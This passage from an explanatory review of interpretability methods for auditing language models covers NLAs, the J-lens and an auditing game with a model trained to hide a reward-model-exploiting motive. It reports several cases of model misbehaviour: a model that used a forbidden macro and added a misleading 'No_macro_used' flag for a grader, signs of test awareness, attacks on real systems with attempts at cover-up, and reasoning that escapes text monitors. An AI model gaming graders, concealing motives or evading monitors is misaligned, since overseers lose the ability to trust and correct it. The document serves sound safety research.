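
The loss can reward this kind of error. If the reconstructor turns the chronicle's name into a vector close to the one for Korean history in general, the false name improves the reconstruction. The deletion tests are consistent with this. On average, removing a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction most, and removing a false but related claim damaged it more than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

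An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but has no such check for a claim about what the model intended. The researchers rely on broad themes and on claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because both were more often right in the cases the researchers could check. These rules may not hold for claims about intentions, because a bias in the verbaliser would also recur across tokens.

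In one case, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The code alone makes that plausible, but the explanations can't confirm it.

### An auditing game with a known answer

Anthropic had earlier built a model with a hidden motive for auditors to find. It trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeds if it discovers that the model knows it is exploiting documented biases.

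Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the model's hidden motive between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same generic text as the NLA found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive. The NLA gave the agents a real advantage, though in a test where someone already knew the motive.

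Two design choices helped the NLA. The first was to start both of its halves as copies of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the fictional study, so the NLA's later training did not need to include it. An auditor of a real model could do the same. The second was the choice of layer, which would be harder for an auditor to make. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and training an NLA at every layer would take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning for one layer took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

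The NLA's benefit also depended on what else the agent could access. Agents given only the pretraining text could find the fictional study by searching for "reward model", and adding the NLA did not improve their results.

### Words that an activation promotes

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to put neurons' outputs into words, takes much less compute to run. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

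A small change to the residual stream $x_t$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ also changes the stream after the last layer, $y_s$, at that position and at later positions $s$. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives these changes to a first approximation. The J-lens averages it over positions and a thousand prompts, and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(x_t)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,x_t)\big).$$

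Here norm is a standard rescaling, $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one context. Suppose a push in some direction raises the score of "rabbit" by 1 in every prompt, and the score of "blue" by 30 in one of the thousand prompts. The averages are 1 and 0.03, so the lens shows "rabbit". The lens misses a direction that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half.

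When Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. On alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown, much as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. On the model with the hidden motive, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

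The J-lens uses the model's vocabulary as its dictionary instead of learning one. As with an SAE, many combinations fit the same activation, and the researchers choose among them by limiting the number of words, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary. The basic lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, cautions that the space the lens describes is only hoped to approximate the one the model thinks in.

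In October 2026, Anthropic published a refinement called the J++ lens. Some positions in the text give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil a plain average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian $J_{\ell,k}$ for each cluster $k$, and combines them with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_k w_k\,J_{\ell,k}.$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new version also computes the Jacobians with less noise and filters out spurious words. In the developers' tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It still uses one fixed matrix per layer, so it can't adapt when a word's role changes with context.

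### Evidence from cases that auditors choose

The faulty translations show that the tool can lead to a discovery, but not how often it does. Auditors choose which transcripts to investigate and which investigations to publish, and nobody outside knows how many explanations suggested a cause that testing didn't confirm. Auditors could partly fix this by recording each hypothesis before they test it. They could also give the same transcripts to a second team without the tool, since someone who read the Russian replies carefully might have thought to check the training data anyway.

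Agreement between tools can make a finding look better supported than it is. A steering vector, an NLA and the J-lens all use the same activations, so an auditor could misread all three in the same way, taking a representation of exam-like text for a belief about being tested. Evidence from outside the activations, such as training data or behaviour under changed prompts, is therefore stronger.

### Two laboratories change course

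In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on tasks with objective results. Smith and colleagues explain that they had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. They learned much more from testing SAEs on specific tasks, including the detection tasks on which linear probes outperformed them. They now advise trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and developing new ones only if those fail. Like Peng, Movva and colleagues, they still find SAEs useful for suggesting hypotheses.

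Anthropic's interpretability team had been the most prominent advocate of full decomposition. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a shift towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text will miss more. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding the root cause of such an incident often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted.

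These reasons are about urgency, and they would hold even if a correct decomposition exists. DeepMind's reasons count more directly against the older programme, although its team says it can't rule out success with more time and doesn't want others to stop working on it.

### The case for continuing to seek the right units

One reader objected to DeepMind's announcement, arguing that important discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance what the discoveries will be good for, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Neither argument is specific to neural networks.

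*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and that if researchers judge it only against less demanding methods that ignore the internals, they will drop work that improves understanding but doesn't win the comparison. The essay says NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbaliser's account of the reasoning one wants to monitor may be fabricated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that NLAs can't show which algorithm a model uses, and that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor.

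The audits so far used provisional ways of dividing a network into features and did not need a settled one. Researchers used dictionary features as the check in the case of the rigged tool, and they knew which layer to read in the auditing game from earlier work with features. If laboratories stop improving such tools, they will have fewer ways to catch an NLA's mistakes.

The newer tools are also poorly suited to showing that something is absent. In the auditing game, agents with an NLA failed to identify the motive at least 85% of the time, even though the model had it. An auditor could rule out such a motive with a complete and correct list of the model's units, but not with a tool that only samples what the model represents.
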